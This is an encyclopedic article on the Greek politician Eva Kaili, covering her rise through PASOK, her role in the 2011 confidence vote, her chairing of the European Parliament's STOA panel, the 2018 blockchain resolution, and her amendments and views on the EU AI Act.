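# Eva Kaili: from Greek television journalist to Vice-President of the European Parliament

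## How did Eva Kaili go from Greek television to the European Parliament?

Eva Kaili, born in Thessaloniki in October 1978, is a Greek former politician. She read the news on the Greek channel Mega, sat in the Greek parliament for the social democratic party PASOK, and was a Member (MEP) of the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber, from 2014 to 2024. There she worked mainly on technology policy, including blockchain and artificial intelligence. She became far better known in December 2022, when Belgian police arrested her in an inquiry into alleged bribes from Qatar and the Parliament removed her as one of its fourteen Vice-Presidents. She denies the charges. DW reported that week that, according to her lawyer, she "had nothing to do with Qatari bribes."

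### Thessaloniki, PASOK and Mega

Kaili had spent about twelve years in PASOK, held a seat on a city council and run once for parliament before she joined the television channel Mega. Short biographies of her tend to reverse this order. In a speaker's profile published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, her work as a journalist and newscaster comes before the start of her political career.

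Kaili joined the youth wing of PASOK, the Panhellenic Socialist Movement, in 1992, in her early teens. PASOK and the conservative New Democracy then took turns governing Greece. The fullest account of her rise within the party is by Dimokidis in *Hard Facts*, a podcast that the Greek magazine LiFO made after her arrest. The account is hostile and sometimes relies on anonymous sources, but it includes recordings of Kaili and details of elections that shorter profiles leave out.

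Kaili studied architecture and civil engineering at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, and later said she had hesitated between architecture and law. In 2001 she headed the architecture students' association. A short 2022 biography on Fortune Greece's website lists a bachelor's degree in architecture and civil engineering and a postgraduate degree in European politics, but no doctorate. The postgraduate degree is a master's in international and European affairs from the University of Piraeus, which she finished in 2008, when she was already a member of parliament.

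Kaili's first elected post was on the city council of Thessaloniki, Greece's second city. Sources disagree on the year. Rafenberg (2022), in *Greek MEP Eva Kaili, ex-TV host accused of taking bribes*, gives 1998, when she was still a student. Dimokidis gives 2002, which is more likely because it fits the details of her candidacy. The PASOK youth wing recommended her, among others, to Spyros Vougias, the mayoral candidate whose list she joined. She became the council's youngest member. Dimokidis also reports that she had help from the office of Akis Tsochatzopoulos, a government minister and a powerful figure in the party's Thessaloniki organisation.

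Two years later, she was the youngest candidate in the 2004 general election. Greek voters choose a party and then mark the names they prefer on its list, so a newcomer with a following can overtake established politicians. According to Dimokidis, Kaili did well enough to take a seat but lost it because of a decision by PASOK's leader, George Papandreou. He had stood in both Thessaloniki and Larissa and could keep only one seat. PASOK had won a single seat in Larissa, and if he had taken it, the district would have had no local PASOK deputy. He kept Thessaloniki, which left Kaili out of parliament. She thought this a great injustice, but Dimokidis thinks Papandreou had good reason.

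Kaili went to Athens and worked as a newscaster from 2004 to 2007 at Mega, one of Greece's largest private channels. Rafenberg writes that most Greeks first came across her there. According to Dimokidis, she had no training in journalism, and after a time the channel gave her the short weekend bulletin at noon, which she read from an autocue. The podcast includes an unnamed technician mocking her delivery, while a fellow presenter, Natalie Kakkava, recalls noon ratings of 27 to 30% and a colleague who worked hard and wanted to learn. Kaili said she left because after three years she wanted to do something different. She had thought about making her own programme but settled on politics.

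### A seat in Athens

In September 2007 she won a seat in the Greek parliament for the first district of Thessaloniki. She was 28 and the youngest PASOK member of the chamber. Her years on television must have helped, since the electoral system rewards familiar names, though nobody has measured by how much. According to Dimokidis, she had also moved away from her patron Tsochatzopoulos after he lost his influence, and towards his rival in the city, Evangelos Venizelos, whose decisions would shape her next seven years.

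In 2008 Mega reported on Greek politicians who had joined Facebook and presented Kaili as one of the first, with 5,000 friends on one page and a second page filling up. She told the reporter she was about to open a third and that she kept meeting her Facebook friends in the street.

The same year, her master's degree became the subject of a public quarrel. Kaili had missed compulsory classes taught at Piraeus by Nikos Kotzias, an informal adviser to Papandreou and later Greece's foreign minister, and said that the election campaign had left her no time for them. Kotzias replied publicly that she expected to pass without having attended a single lesson or done the assignments. She wrote to the rector asking for a committee of professors to examine her instead, the department's general assembly agreed, and she passed. Dimokidis, the source for this account, plainly sides with Kotzias, but even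 in this version she earned the degree through an examination that the department had approved.

Kaili kept her seat in the 2009 election, which brought PASOK to power with Papandreou as prime minister. According to her curriculum vitae, she served on the parliamentary committees for culture and education, for defence and foreign affairs, and for Greeks living abroad. She also belonged to the Greek delegations to the assemblies of NATO, the Black Sea Economic Cooperation organisation and the Union for the Mediterranean. These are ordinary postings for a young backbencher, and few people outside Greece had heard of her before the first week of November 2011.

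### The confidence vote of November 2011

By then the Greek state could not borrow from private lenders on terms it could afford. It depended on loans from other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund, which came in instalments, with demands for spending cuts. Papandreou had just agreed a new rescue package with the eurozone's leaders when he announced, without warning, that he would put it to a referendum. European leaders said this would amount to a vote on keeping the euro. The Journal reported that they also threatened to withhold an €8 billion instalment that Greece needed to avoid default.

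PASOK's deputies began to rebel within a day. Milena Apostolaki left the parliamentary group that Tuesday to fight the referendum as an independent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Greek bailout*. Her departure left the party with 152 of the 300 seats before a confidence vote due that Friday. Kaili then announced that she would not support the government. Without her, Papandreou could count on 151 votes, the smallest possible majority of the full chamber.

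More defections seemed certain. Proto Thema's *PASOK PG down to 146 seats*, written as the news came in, reported that Elena Panariti had followed Kaili in refusing her vote and that two more deputies, Dimitris Lintzeris and Kostas Kartalis, had distanced themselves from the prime minister. The newspaper concluded that PASOK had lost its majority, but its count of 146 must have left out expected rebels, since the party still had 152 deputies when the vote came.

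Papandreou then dropped the referendum, which Kaili gave as her reason for reconsidering. In a statement that Dimokidis reproduces, she said that she felt vindicated and that "the data on which I had based my decisions have been overturned." She did not yet promise her vote. She complained that she could get nothing concrete from Papandreou about talks with the other parties, and she said that some of the attacks on her came only because she was a woman. Meanwhile, senior PASOK figures made their own support conditional on a pledge to seek a coalition. Papandreou gave that pledge in his speech before the vote. According to Firstpost's *Greek PM wins confidence vote, pledges transition* (2011), he promised to step aside if necessary and to seek a cross-party government that would last four months.

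Deputies voted one by one in the early hours of Saturday 5 November, and the government won by 153 to 145, according to MercoPress' *Greek PM wins vote of confidence and calls for national unity government* (2011). Kaili voted yes, as did every other PASOK deputy and one independent, according to International Business Times. Together they made up the 153 votes. Some accounts say 155 PASOK deputies backed the government, but the final tally rules that out. The independent was a former PASOK member, and WRVO (2011) reported that the party readmitted her after the vote.

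Kaili's interview with the British journalist Harriet Alexander, published that Saturday, makes her apparent climbdown look smaller. "He has to step down," she said of Papandreou before the vote, adding that he had told his deputies he was willing and that it might take a few days. This suggests she was voting for a handover to a coalition, and the yes vote kept the government in place long enough to arrange one. Her objection to the referendum was also practical. She told Alexander (2011), in *Greek MP who wants Papandreou to quit*, that Papandreou's intentions were good but his timing was bad, because Greeks were so angry that they would have voted against him whatever the question. She also criticised the lenders, who she thought should have made sure that their money went to the right place. Papandreou resigned within the week, and Loukas Papademos, a former central banker, formed a coalition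 government.

Accounts differ on how large a part Kaili played. Alexander counted her among the politicians who forced Papandreou towards a coalition, while Dimokidis says she led a revolt on behalf of Venizelos, then finance minister and Papandreou's rival in the party. The order of events supports Alexander's more modest version. Apostolaki had already gone, others were wavering, and the anger of the eurozone governments would have put pressure on PASOK's deputies even without Kaili. Still, her announcement cut the majority to its minimum just days before the vote. Years later, in The Parliament Magazine's *5 questions with... Eva Kaili*, she said that the German news magazine Der Spiegel had called her one of the most influential women in politics for her stand "when Greece held its referendum in 2011". Greece held no referendum that year, and the claim about Der Spiegel rests on her word.

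### From Athens to Brussels

PASOK, which many Greeks blamed for the cuts, lost most of its seats in the May 2012 election. According to Dimokidis, Kaili came first in Thessaloniki, presumably among the party's own candidates, but she lost her place in the same way as in 2004. Venizelos, who had succeeded Papandreou as party leader, had no other seat open to him and took the one in Thessaloniki, ending Kaili's four and a half years in the Greek parliament.

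Venizelos, who had taken her seat, then made her president of the Research Centre for Equality Issues, a public body that works on gender equality, and later the party's press representative. Kaili would later tell The Parliament Magazine that she had always chosen to stand for election rather than seek an appointment. This is true of most of her career, but the presidency of the equality centre was an appointment. She kept the press post for some time after leaving for Brussels. In January 2015, when Papandreou founded his own party a few weeks before a general election, Kaili accused him on PASOK's behalf of trying to split the party his father had founded.

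In the European election of May 2014, PASOK ran as part of Elia (the Olive Tree), an alliance it had formed with smaller centre-left groups. The alliance won about 8% of the vote and two of Greece's 21 seats. Kaili took one and Nikos Androulakis, who would later lead PASOK, took the other. A newspaper report quoted by Dimokidis described Kaili as the candidate with the most votes, so she owed her seat to voters who chose her by name. She has said that she once won election with a "no budget campaign" run mainly on social media. She did not say which election, and nobody else appears to have confirmed the claim.

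Kaili entered the European Parliament in July 2014. Voters in each EU country choose their MEPs every five years from national lists, but the members sit by political group instead of by country. The groups share out committee places, speaking time and the drafting of texts, so an MEP who belongs to none has little influence. Kaili joined the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group in which PASOK's members had long sat and then the second largest in the chamber.

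Most of an MEP's legislative work happens in committee. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and the Parliament sends the proposal to the committee that covers its subject. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the Parliament's changes, while shadow rapporteurs follow the proposal for the other political groups. The committee votes on the draft, then the full Parliament votes, and the law passes only if the national governments also agree. A member of a small national delegation can therefore influence European law by being assigned important proposals. Over the following years Kaili sat on the committees for employment, for economic and monetary affairs (ECON) and for industry, research and energy (ITRE), whose remit includes digital policy. From 2014 to 2019 she also chaired the Parliament's delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, where she had earlier represented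 Greece.

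## What did she do on technology in the European Parliament?

Kaili worked on technology mainly through the industry committee (ITRE) and the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of MEPs that commissions expert studies. She chaired STOA from 2017 to 2022. The panel does not make law, and the 2018 resolution on blockchain that did most for her reputation in the field was not binding. But her posts gave her a say in which new technologies the Parliament discussed and how early it took a position on them.

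### Her posts

By October 2014, Kaili sat on the Industry, Research and Energy committee (ITRE) and the Economic and Monetary Affairs committee (ECON). She later joined the Budgets committee, a committee of inquiry into the Pegasus spyware, and the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). The Parliament set up AIDA in 2020 as a temporary committee to study the effects of AI. It could recommend laws but could not amend them. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German conservative.

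Kaili was a substitute member of the Budgets committee. Substitutes can speak and draft texts, but they vote only when a full member from their group is absent. Short biographies tend not to distinguish substitutes from full members. *Eva Kaili*, a profile by the Milken Institute, an American think tank, lists five committees, including Budgets, as though she had the same standing on each.

Biographies also give different dates for her time at STOA, but the Parliament's own records settle most of them. The panel met on 22 October 2014 to choose its leaders, and the S&D group nominated Kaili for first Vice-Chair before she had arrived. According to the minutes of STOA (2014), a Bulgarian colleague confirmed that she was willing, nobody else stood, and the members elected her by acclamation. When she arrived, she accepted and named cloud computing as one of her priorities.

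Paul Rübig, an Austrian conservative, became Chair at the same meeting. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2014) reported that the new leaders would serve for two and a half years, which put the next election in spring 2017. By 18 May 2017 Kaili and Rübig had swapped places. The minutes of STOA's meeting that day list her as Chair and him as first Vice-Chair (STOA, 2017).

The European election of 2019 brought new members to the panel, which kept Kaili as Chair after a vote on 24 October, according to Kuljanic and Millar (2019) on the Parliament's research blog. Her deputies were Christian Ehler, a German conservative, and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal. Her new term was also to last two and a half years, according to European Science-Media Hub's *Meet the new Members of the STOA Panel* (2019). Ehler succeeded her. *Christian Ehler is the new STOA chair*, a notice from the European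 Chemical Society (EuChemS), dates his election to 10 March, which must mean 2022, two months after Kaili became a Vice-President of the Parliament. The usual dates for her time as Chair, 2017 to 2022, are therefore right. Before that, she had been first Vice-Chair since 2014.

### How STOA works

The Parliament founded STOA in 1987 to give its members independent advice on science and technology. Parliamentary committees nominate MEPs to the panel, and the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for STOA joins automatically. The panel had 25 members when Kaili won her second term. It now has 27, from 11 committees, according to *European Parliament*, a page on the website of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies. The Chair, the two Vice-Chairs and the responsible Vice-President form a Bureau that prepares the panel's meetings.

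A study begins as a proposal on the panel's agenda. For a meeting in September 2017, STOA (2017) listed proposals on internet addiction, the economic return from the Galileo satellite navigation system, and "Algorithmic opportunities and accountability". The panel chooses which projects to take on, and staff in the Parliament's research service then usually contract a university, institute, consultancy or individual researcher to do the work. These outside experts describe the state of the field and assess policy options, then the panel hears the results. The same agenda included a presentation of a finished study on new ways to finance transport infrastructure.

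STOA is an advisory body, as Rübig reminded the members in 2014, so a committee working on a law can use its work or ignore it. The Chair has influence earlier, because she helps to prepare the agenda and presides when the members choose their subjects. She also speaks for the panel to governments, companies and researchers.

Some of the agenda matched Kaili's own interests. In November 2017, STOA (2017) put a workshop on electronic voting and blockchain before its members, about ten weeks before she tabled her draft resolution on blockchain in ITRE. The final resolution included a request to evaluate electronic voting systems. The March 2018 agenda (STOA, 2018) mentions a delegation to Silicon Valley and New York planned for May.

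According to Kuljanic and Millar, STOA studied subjects ranging from the Ebola outbreak and organic food to robotics between 2014 and 2019, and a large group of its studies covered AI, algorithms, disinformation and blockchain. In April 2019 the panel published a study of algorithmic accountability by a team led by Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham. The team proposed that public bodies assess the likely effects of automated decision systems before using them, and that a specialised regulator oversee such systems.

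A study by the legal scholar Michèle Finck on blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, followed three months later. Finck found two basic conflicts. The GDPR assumes that an identifiable person or organisation controls the data, while a blockchain spreads control among many participants. The law also gives people rights to have data corrected or erased, but blockchains are designed so that past entries are very hard to change. Finck concluded that a blockchain's compliance depends on how it works, and recommended that regulators issue guidance rather than that the law be rewritten. Outside experts wrote both studies, so neither is evidence of Kaili's own views.

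### C4AI and the OECD partnership

In 2019 STOA launched the Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which Kaili also chaired. It was mostly a way of organising more of STOA's work on AI and had no legislative powers. Its task was to give MEPs and the public expertise on what AI could do and on its ethical, legal and economic effects. Kaili said it would promote "public trust, transparency and reflection" about the technology and help EU policymakers legislate (García Higuera, 2020, *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces*).

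C4AI was meant to work with other organisations, the most prominent of which was the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares policies and sets standards. The OECD's Global Parliamentary Network then brought together legislators from 42 countries. They asked for a group on AI at a meeting in October 2019, and the OECD created one. STOA's members agreed to a partnership with the network on 11 September 2020, and the two sides announced it on 2 December at an online meeting of the AI group. According to García Higuera, 120 members of parliaments and more than 100 parliamentary staff attended.

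Kaili called the partnership an important milestone for AI governance and said the two institutions were joining forces on an ethical framework. The concrete plans were smaller, consisting of a "Legislative Observatory on AI" and several joint communication projects. The OECD's member countries had already adopted its AI principles in 2019, and STOA could not adopt rules for the Parliament, so a joint framework could only have been advice.

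The one clear result is the launch meeting. Officials from the OECD and the European Commission reported on their work, MEPs explained the Parliament's proposals on AI ethics, and Kaili moderated a session in which members of several parliaments compared what they were doing at home. Such comparisons have some value for legislators who face the same questions separately, but it is unclear whether the observatory ever opened or whether the partners produced the ethical framework.

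### The blockchain resolution of 2018

Kaili had more direct control over the Parliament's resolution on distributed ledger technologies and blockchains, for which she was rapporteur. A distributed ledger is a digital record that many computers share without a central keeper. In a blockchain, the best-known type, the computers group transactions into blocks and link each block to the one before. To falsify an old entry, someone would have to change many copies. Supporters hope this will let strangers deal directly with each other, without paying a bank or another intermediary to vouch for them. The resolution's subtitle, "building trust with disintermediation", refers to this idea.

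EU laws start with a proposal from the Commission, but this text came from the ITRE committee, which wanted to question the Commission about blockchain and have the Parliament adopt a position after the debate. Kaili (2018) tabled the first draft, *Distributed ledger technologies and blockchains*, on the committee's behalf on 30 January. Six shadow rapporteurs worked on it with her, according to the page *Distributed ledger technologies and blockchains* on Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's procedural records. One was Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative who later became the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. The full Parliament debated the text on 1 October 2018 and adopted it two days later.

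The final version, the European Parliament's *Distributed ledger technologies and blockchains* (2018), has 78 numbered paragraphs, many of them in praise of the technology's potential. MEPs wrote that households could use it to sell each other green energy, patients to decide who sees their health records, and customs officers to spot counterfeit goods. They also saw uses in university diplomas, copyright, land registries and tax monitoring. The resolution gives little evidence for these claims, and MEPs conceded in its introduction that "the risks and problems of the technology are not yet completely known".

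Its requests to the Commission are more useful, and several concern the ledgers themselves. Computers that share a ledger need a procedure for agreeing on which entries are valid, and the Parliament wanted research into how much energy the different procedures use. Some use far more electricity than others. In proof-of-work, which Bitcoin uses, computers compete to solve puzzles that take a great deal of calculation. The Parliament also wanted authorities to develop stress tests for blockchain applications, and the Commission to monitor whether quantum computers might weaken their security.

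The Parliament also asked the Commission to find out whether smart contracts were enforceable in each EU country. A smart contract is a program on a ledger that carries out an agreement automatically, for instance by releasing a payment when goods arrive. The Parliament asked for disclosure rules for initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens to the public, and for an observatory to monitor these sales. It also wanted platforms using distributed ledgers to track EU money going to non-governmental organisations, to make the recipients more accountable.

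The weakest part of the resolution is its treatment of personal data. MEPs repeatedly described the technology as a way for citizens to control their own information. But that control is limited if people cannot delete their data, and MEPs acknowledged that the "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand deletion, "is not easily applicable in this technology". The Parliament asked the Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor for guidance, and Finck found the conflict still unresolved the following year.

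The Parliament said that the EU should not regulate distributed ledgers as such and should try to remove barriers to their use. Kaili, quoted by the law firm William Fry, wanted the EU to become the "leading player in the field of blockchain" but warned that this would take "institutional and legal certainty". In other words, she thought companies would invest in Europe if they knew which rules applied.

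The resolution was non-binding, as Mondaq's *European Parliament favours innovation friendly blockchain regulation* noted. The Commission sent a formal response in February 2019 and, in September 2020, proposed two laws that addressed some of the same issues. The DLT Pilot Regime, adopted in 2022, allows firms to trade and settle securities on distributed ledgers with exemptions from some of the usual rules. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023, requires most companies that offer crypto-assets to the public to publish a document explaining the project and its risks.

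MiCA imposes the kind of disclosure that the Parliament's resolution had sought for coin offerings and, like the resolution, regulates the people who issue and trade crypto-assets rather than the underlying technology. It is hard to say how much credit Kaili deserves for this. The EU's securities regulator had warned about coin offerings in 2017, and the Commission had published its own plan for financial technology in March 2018, seven months before the Parliament voted. Stefan Berger, a German conservative, was the Parliament's rapporteur for MiCA. The resolution probably helped show that MEPs from several groups would support such rules.

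### How much EU law did she write?

The Milken Institute's profile calls Kaili the "draftsperson" of legislation on nine subjects, including blockchain, AI, cybersecurity and financial technology. This is only loosely true of blockchain, where she was the rapporteur for a resolution rather than legislation.

The profile also lists three laws, and other MEPs led the Parliament's work on all of them. José Manuel Fernandes, a Portuguese conservative, was a lead rapporteur on EFSI2 and InvestEU, two programmes that use EU guarantees to encourage investment. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish conservative, led the work on FuelEU Maritime, which limits the greenhouse gas emissions of the energy that ships use. EFSI2 is linked to Kaili's work because the blockchain resolution welcomed a decision to make distributed ledgers eligible for EFSI2 funding.

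"Draftsperson" may still fairly describe a smaller role. When several committees have an interest in a law, one takes the lead and the others can send it opinions. The Parliament long used "draftsman" or "draftsperson" for the member who writes such an opinion. That member can get useful amendments into the law, but most readers of a short biography will think the word means she was the law's main author.

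Kaili often spoke about artificial intelligence, but she was not a lead rapporteur on the AI Act, the EU's general law on the subject, and did not write ITRE's opinion on it. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament's lead rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Kaili's own group, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian conservative who is easy to confuse with Kaili because of her first name and committee, wrote ITRE's opinion. The Parliament settled its negotiating position in June 2023, six months after Kaili's arrest.

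### Pilot projects

Kaili could also promote technology through the EU budget. The Parliament can add small experimental schemes, called pilot projects, to the annual budget before any law provides for them. MEPs propose them, and the Commission runs them and awards the money.

Her use of pilot projects came under scrutiny after her arrest. In a written question to the Commission, *Approval of 26 pilot projects proposed by Eva Kaili*, the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose (2023) cited a Politico report that Kaili had won approval for 26 pilot projects between 2016 and 2022. Schaldemose compared this with a total of 470 pilot projects and preparatory actions, a related type of scheme, between 2016 and 2021. The periods differ slightly, but the Parliament had more than 700 members, so the average was below one each.

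Schaldemose also wrote that one of Kaili's projects had gone to a consortium that included Made Group, which Kaili's sister Mantalena had co-founded, and that another used an app the firm had developed. In the question, which two other Danish Social Democrats supported, Schaldemose asked how the Commission prevented conflicts of interest between people who proposed pilot projects and those who benefited from them. She did not accuse either sister of an offence or suggest that Kaili had chosen the contractor.

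## What did she say about artificial intelligence and how to govern it?

Kaili wanted binding European law on AI, strict where the technology threatened people's rights and light elsewhere. She thought it would also help European companies. She warned most often about manipulation and surveillance. In public she tended to speak in general terms and to predict what the Parliament would do. Her written amendments to the AI Act are more specific and considerably stricter.

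The amendments are imperfect evidence of her views, because MEPs often sign them jointly and staff help to write them. Parltrack's *50 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes several that she filed twice, in different committees. But signing was voluntary, so the amendments are a fair guide to what she was willing to support.

### The risks she named

Kaili gave her broadest warning about AI in June 2021, in a statement to a committee of the Boston Global Forum, an American think tank. She said that AI and the mass collection of data had "the power to challenge and dismantle the fundamentals of our democracy", according to Boston Global Forum's *Eva Kaili participated at the AI International Accord Committee* (2021). She added that technological change was "far from being deterministic", meaning that governments could manage it for people's benefit.

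She explained the threat to democracy more fully that October at TransformX, a conference held by Scale AI, an American company that prepares data for training AI systems. She spoke with Michael Kratsios, a Scale executive and former chief technology officer of the United States. In Scale AI's *AI Regulation is Coming* (2021), she gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the Facebook data of millions of people without their consent. She feared that systems with this much information could change people's political decisions without their noticing. The case is good evidence that companies misused personal data, but it is much less clear that the consultancy's advertising changed many votes.

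She had already raised concerns about surveillance in October 2020, when she told the full Parliament that scientists needed good data quickly, but with "clear consent", and that people should have a choice when devices recorded them or their location (European Parliament (2020)). In March 2022 she proposed a rule that would let users stop apps from keeping a microphone or camera constantly open. She also wanted the AI Act to guarantee people who chose an "offline life" offline alternatives, especially for essential services.

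At TransformX she said predictive policing and mind-reading still seemed like science fiction, although people had begun to discuss them seriously. Within six months she had proposed banning both. One amendment would have outlawed systems that use profiling to predict who will commit a crime, and another the use of brain data to read or influence people's thoughts against their will.

Kaili told Kratsios that AI systems are imperfect because people design them, and she expected the law to require companies to monitor them for bias. Her priority was health care, because a biased algorithm there could exclude patients. She did not discuss how companies should measure bias or how much the law should tolerate.

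In an amendment, she proposed that the EU consider an "Artificial Intelligence Adjustment Fund" to help countries whose workers AI might displace. Parltrack also lists the amendment under another MEP, so it was a joint proposal. It included no budget or explanation of what the new fund would add to the EU's existing fund for workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings.

In May 2020, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, Kaili also sought to protect writers and artists whose work developers use to train AI. She proposed that developers keep an auditable record of their data and, with some exceptions, get permission from copyright holders when AI output derives from protected work, according to Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2015(INI)*. The AI Act now requires companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content,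 which is much less than she proposed.

In her only known remark on military AI, she told a Greek outlet that she expected the EU to adopt stricter rules for autonomous weapons. The interview, which Greek City Times translated, appears to date from 2020. The AI Act contains no such rules, because both the Commission's draft and the final law exclude military systems.

She came close to discussing loss of control over advanced AI once, at TransformX. While explaining how much the term AI covers, she said it ranged from simple automation to "super intelligence, where we cannot understand the decisions being taken". The transcript is garbled here, but she seems to have meant that people would have "minimum control" if such systems also acted autonomously. She then moved on to the Parliament's efforts to educate itself. The "existential question" she mentioned later was about what kind of future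 people wanted. Her interviews and her AI Act amendments contain nothing else about loss of control, and nothing about AI causing a catastrophe. She may have discussed these dangers elsewhere, so this does not show that she dismissed them.

### From a code of ethics to binding law

Kaili's support for strict rules grew over about three years. In February 2019 the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and robotics by 572 votes to 54, according to the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*. She was the S&D group's shadow rapporteur for it. The rapporteur, the British conservative Ashley Fox, wanted a code of ethics and told colleagues not to become "a Parliament of Luddites". The debate transcript, the European Parliament's *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική* (2019), contains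 no speech by Kaili, but she later said the resolution had laid the foundations of Europe's ethical rules for AI.

By January 2020 she was calling for "smart regulation" to protect privacy, human rights and democracy. She said at a debate in the Parliament that "lack of regulation is not the best thing to do", because problems multiply and become harder to reverse. Dartford (2020) reported the remark for Euronews in *'Artificial Intelligence may be life or death for you,' says Vestager*.

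Kaili defended the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which sorted AI by risk. It would ban a few uses and allow "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help judges, only if companies met strict requirements for data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would mainly need a notice telling people what they were dealing with, and most other AI would face no new duties.

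Kaili told Kratsios that one check before a product went on sale would not be enough, because AI systems change during their lifetime. Many change only when their developers update them, but updates can be frequent, so the case for continued monitoring is sound. She expected national authorities to do most of the inspections, with an EU body supervising them.

Her position on trade secrets is less clear. In May 2020 she proposed that digital companies open their algorithms to the authorities on request and correct any whose intended result was unlawful or unethical, according to Parltrack's *18 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2018(INL)*. Speaking to an industry audience in 2021, she predicted only "some access" to source code in specific cases, probably high-risk ones. She may have softened her view, or been guessing what the Parliament would accept. The final law is close to her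 prediction, giving authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems only under narrow conditions.

Kaili also supported voluntary rules. She wanted companies to review the ethics of their own products, and engineers to follow a professional code that would let them consider more than their employer's profits. The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, was discussing such a code. Engineers make many decisions that managers never see, but an employer can overrule or dismiss an engineer who objects, and Kaili did not say what would protect one who followed the code.

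### A social contract and an international accord

In her Boston statement, Kaili called for a "new social contract" to make any international system for governing AI inclusive and trustworthy. She offered the EU as a model, calling it a "supranational social contract", and hoped its principles could form the basis of a worldwide AI accord.

The comparison is weak because EU law works across borders only where member states have accepted common courts and an elected parliament, and a worldwide accord would have neither. Her plan at TransformX was more modest. Organisations such as the OECD, the IEEE and the International Labour Organization would agree on minimum standards, and governments would then decide which to put into law and which to leave to a code of conduct. She thought even China might join, since it was drafting its own privacy rules, though she admitted she did not know how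 China applied them in practice.

She had made a similar argument in December 2020, when STOA and the OECD announced their partnership on AI. García Higuera reported that she stressed the need to "get things right" at global level during the pandemic. Early Covid-19 data offered a practical reason for common standards. She told Kratsios that EU countries had recorded the data in different ways, so nobody could merge the records to see how the disease was spreading or which treatments worked.

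For individuals, the contract seems to have meant more control over their data. "I'm not pro-banning technologies", she told Kratsios. She wanted people to be able to refuse to let companies use their data, or to be rewarded for allowing it. She did not address how these two ideas can conflict, since people who need money are less free to refuse.

Kaili's interest in giving individuals more control also led her to blockchain. With Dimitrios Psarrakis, a specialist in financial technology at the Parliament, she edited *Disintermediation Economics* (2021), a collection of essays on how blockchain might affect markets and public policy. Their biographies on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's website describe her as the rapporteur of the 2018 blockchain resolution and him as its "draftsperson", which suggests that he wrote much of it. The book is much more about blockchain than AI, and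 because it is an edited collection, it reveals little about her own opinions.

### Would regulation help European companies?

As with blockchain, Kaili argued that clear rules would encourage companies to invest. One law would replace 27 sets of national rules, and small firms with harmless products would face few new duties. She also thought Europe's standards could spread abroad, as she believed the GDPR's had.

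Her strongest argument is about a single market. A company that can follow one law in every EU country spends less on lawyers and can expand more easily. But the benefit depends on national governments applying the law. In the Greek City Times interview, Kaili herself complained that Greece had failed to apply EU rules on financial technology directly, so its banks overcharged for services that were free in other member states.

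Kaili told Kratsios that even the GDPR, then three years into operation, was outdated because technology moved so fast. One of her amendments would have let the Commission add to the AI Act's list of banned uses without a new law. That power would have made it easier to respond to new dangers, but given companies less warning and less certainty about the rules. The EU has since added a ban through the slower process of amending the Act. The 2026 amendment outlaws apps that create fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

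Some of her amendments also fit poorly with her promise to spare harmless products. She wanted all AI systems to be "explainable by design", whatever their purpose. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies had given a good reason against this in January 2020, at the debate where Kaili called for smart regulation. He said that being able to explain an AI system matters a great deal when it decides which patient gets the only available kidney, but hardly at all when it cuts a data centre's energy use and harms nobody. A rule for all AI would also have been hardest to meet for the most capable systems, since even their developers struggle to explain them.

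Her own explanation of why Europe was behind casts doubt on her hopes for European leadership. She told the Greek interviewer that Europe had excellent research and start-ups but too little private capital for companies that wanted to grow, so successful ones left for America. Clear rules might reassure some investors, but they cannot supply the missing capital. She also conceded that competition with the United States and China meant Europe could not be "absolute" about data protection. So she knew that strict rules could have drawbacks, even though she usually presented regulation and innovation as supporting each other.

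### Her amendments and the AI Act

In her Boston statement, Kaili praised the AI Act for "prohibiting mass surveillance, intrusive monitoring and social scoring practices". This overstated the bans in the Commission's draft, which prohibited social scoring only by or for public authorities and let the police use live facial recognition in public for three purposes, including the search for missing children. Her amendments of March and June 2022 would have brought the law much closer to her description.

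| Subject | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Kaili's amendments, 2022 | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban with three exceptions | Ban on all large-scale biometric surveillance, including at work | Ban with similar exceptions |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | High-risk | Ban | Ban if based only on profiling or personality |
| Sorting people by ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Duty to inform people | Ban | Ban on most such uses |
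| Reading or influencing thoughts through brain data | No specific rule | Ban if harmful or against a person's will | No specific ban, but a general one on harmful manipulation |
| AI that delivers online advertising | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| EU-level oversight | Board of national authorities | Independent agency within two years | Board, plus an AI Office inside the Commission |

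The law has moved closer to her position on crime prediction and biometric sorting, but it is hard to credit her personally. The Parliament included both bans in the negotiating position it adopted after her arrest, and many other MEPs supported them. A ban on live facial recognition was a priority for her whole group, according to the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. National governments then insisted on exceptions for the police.

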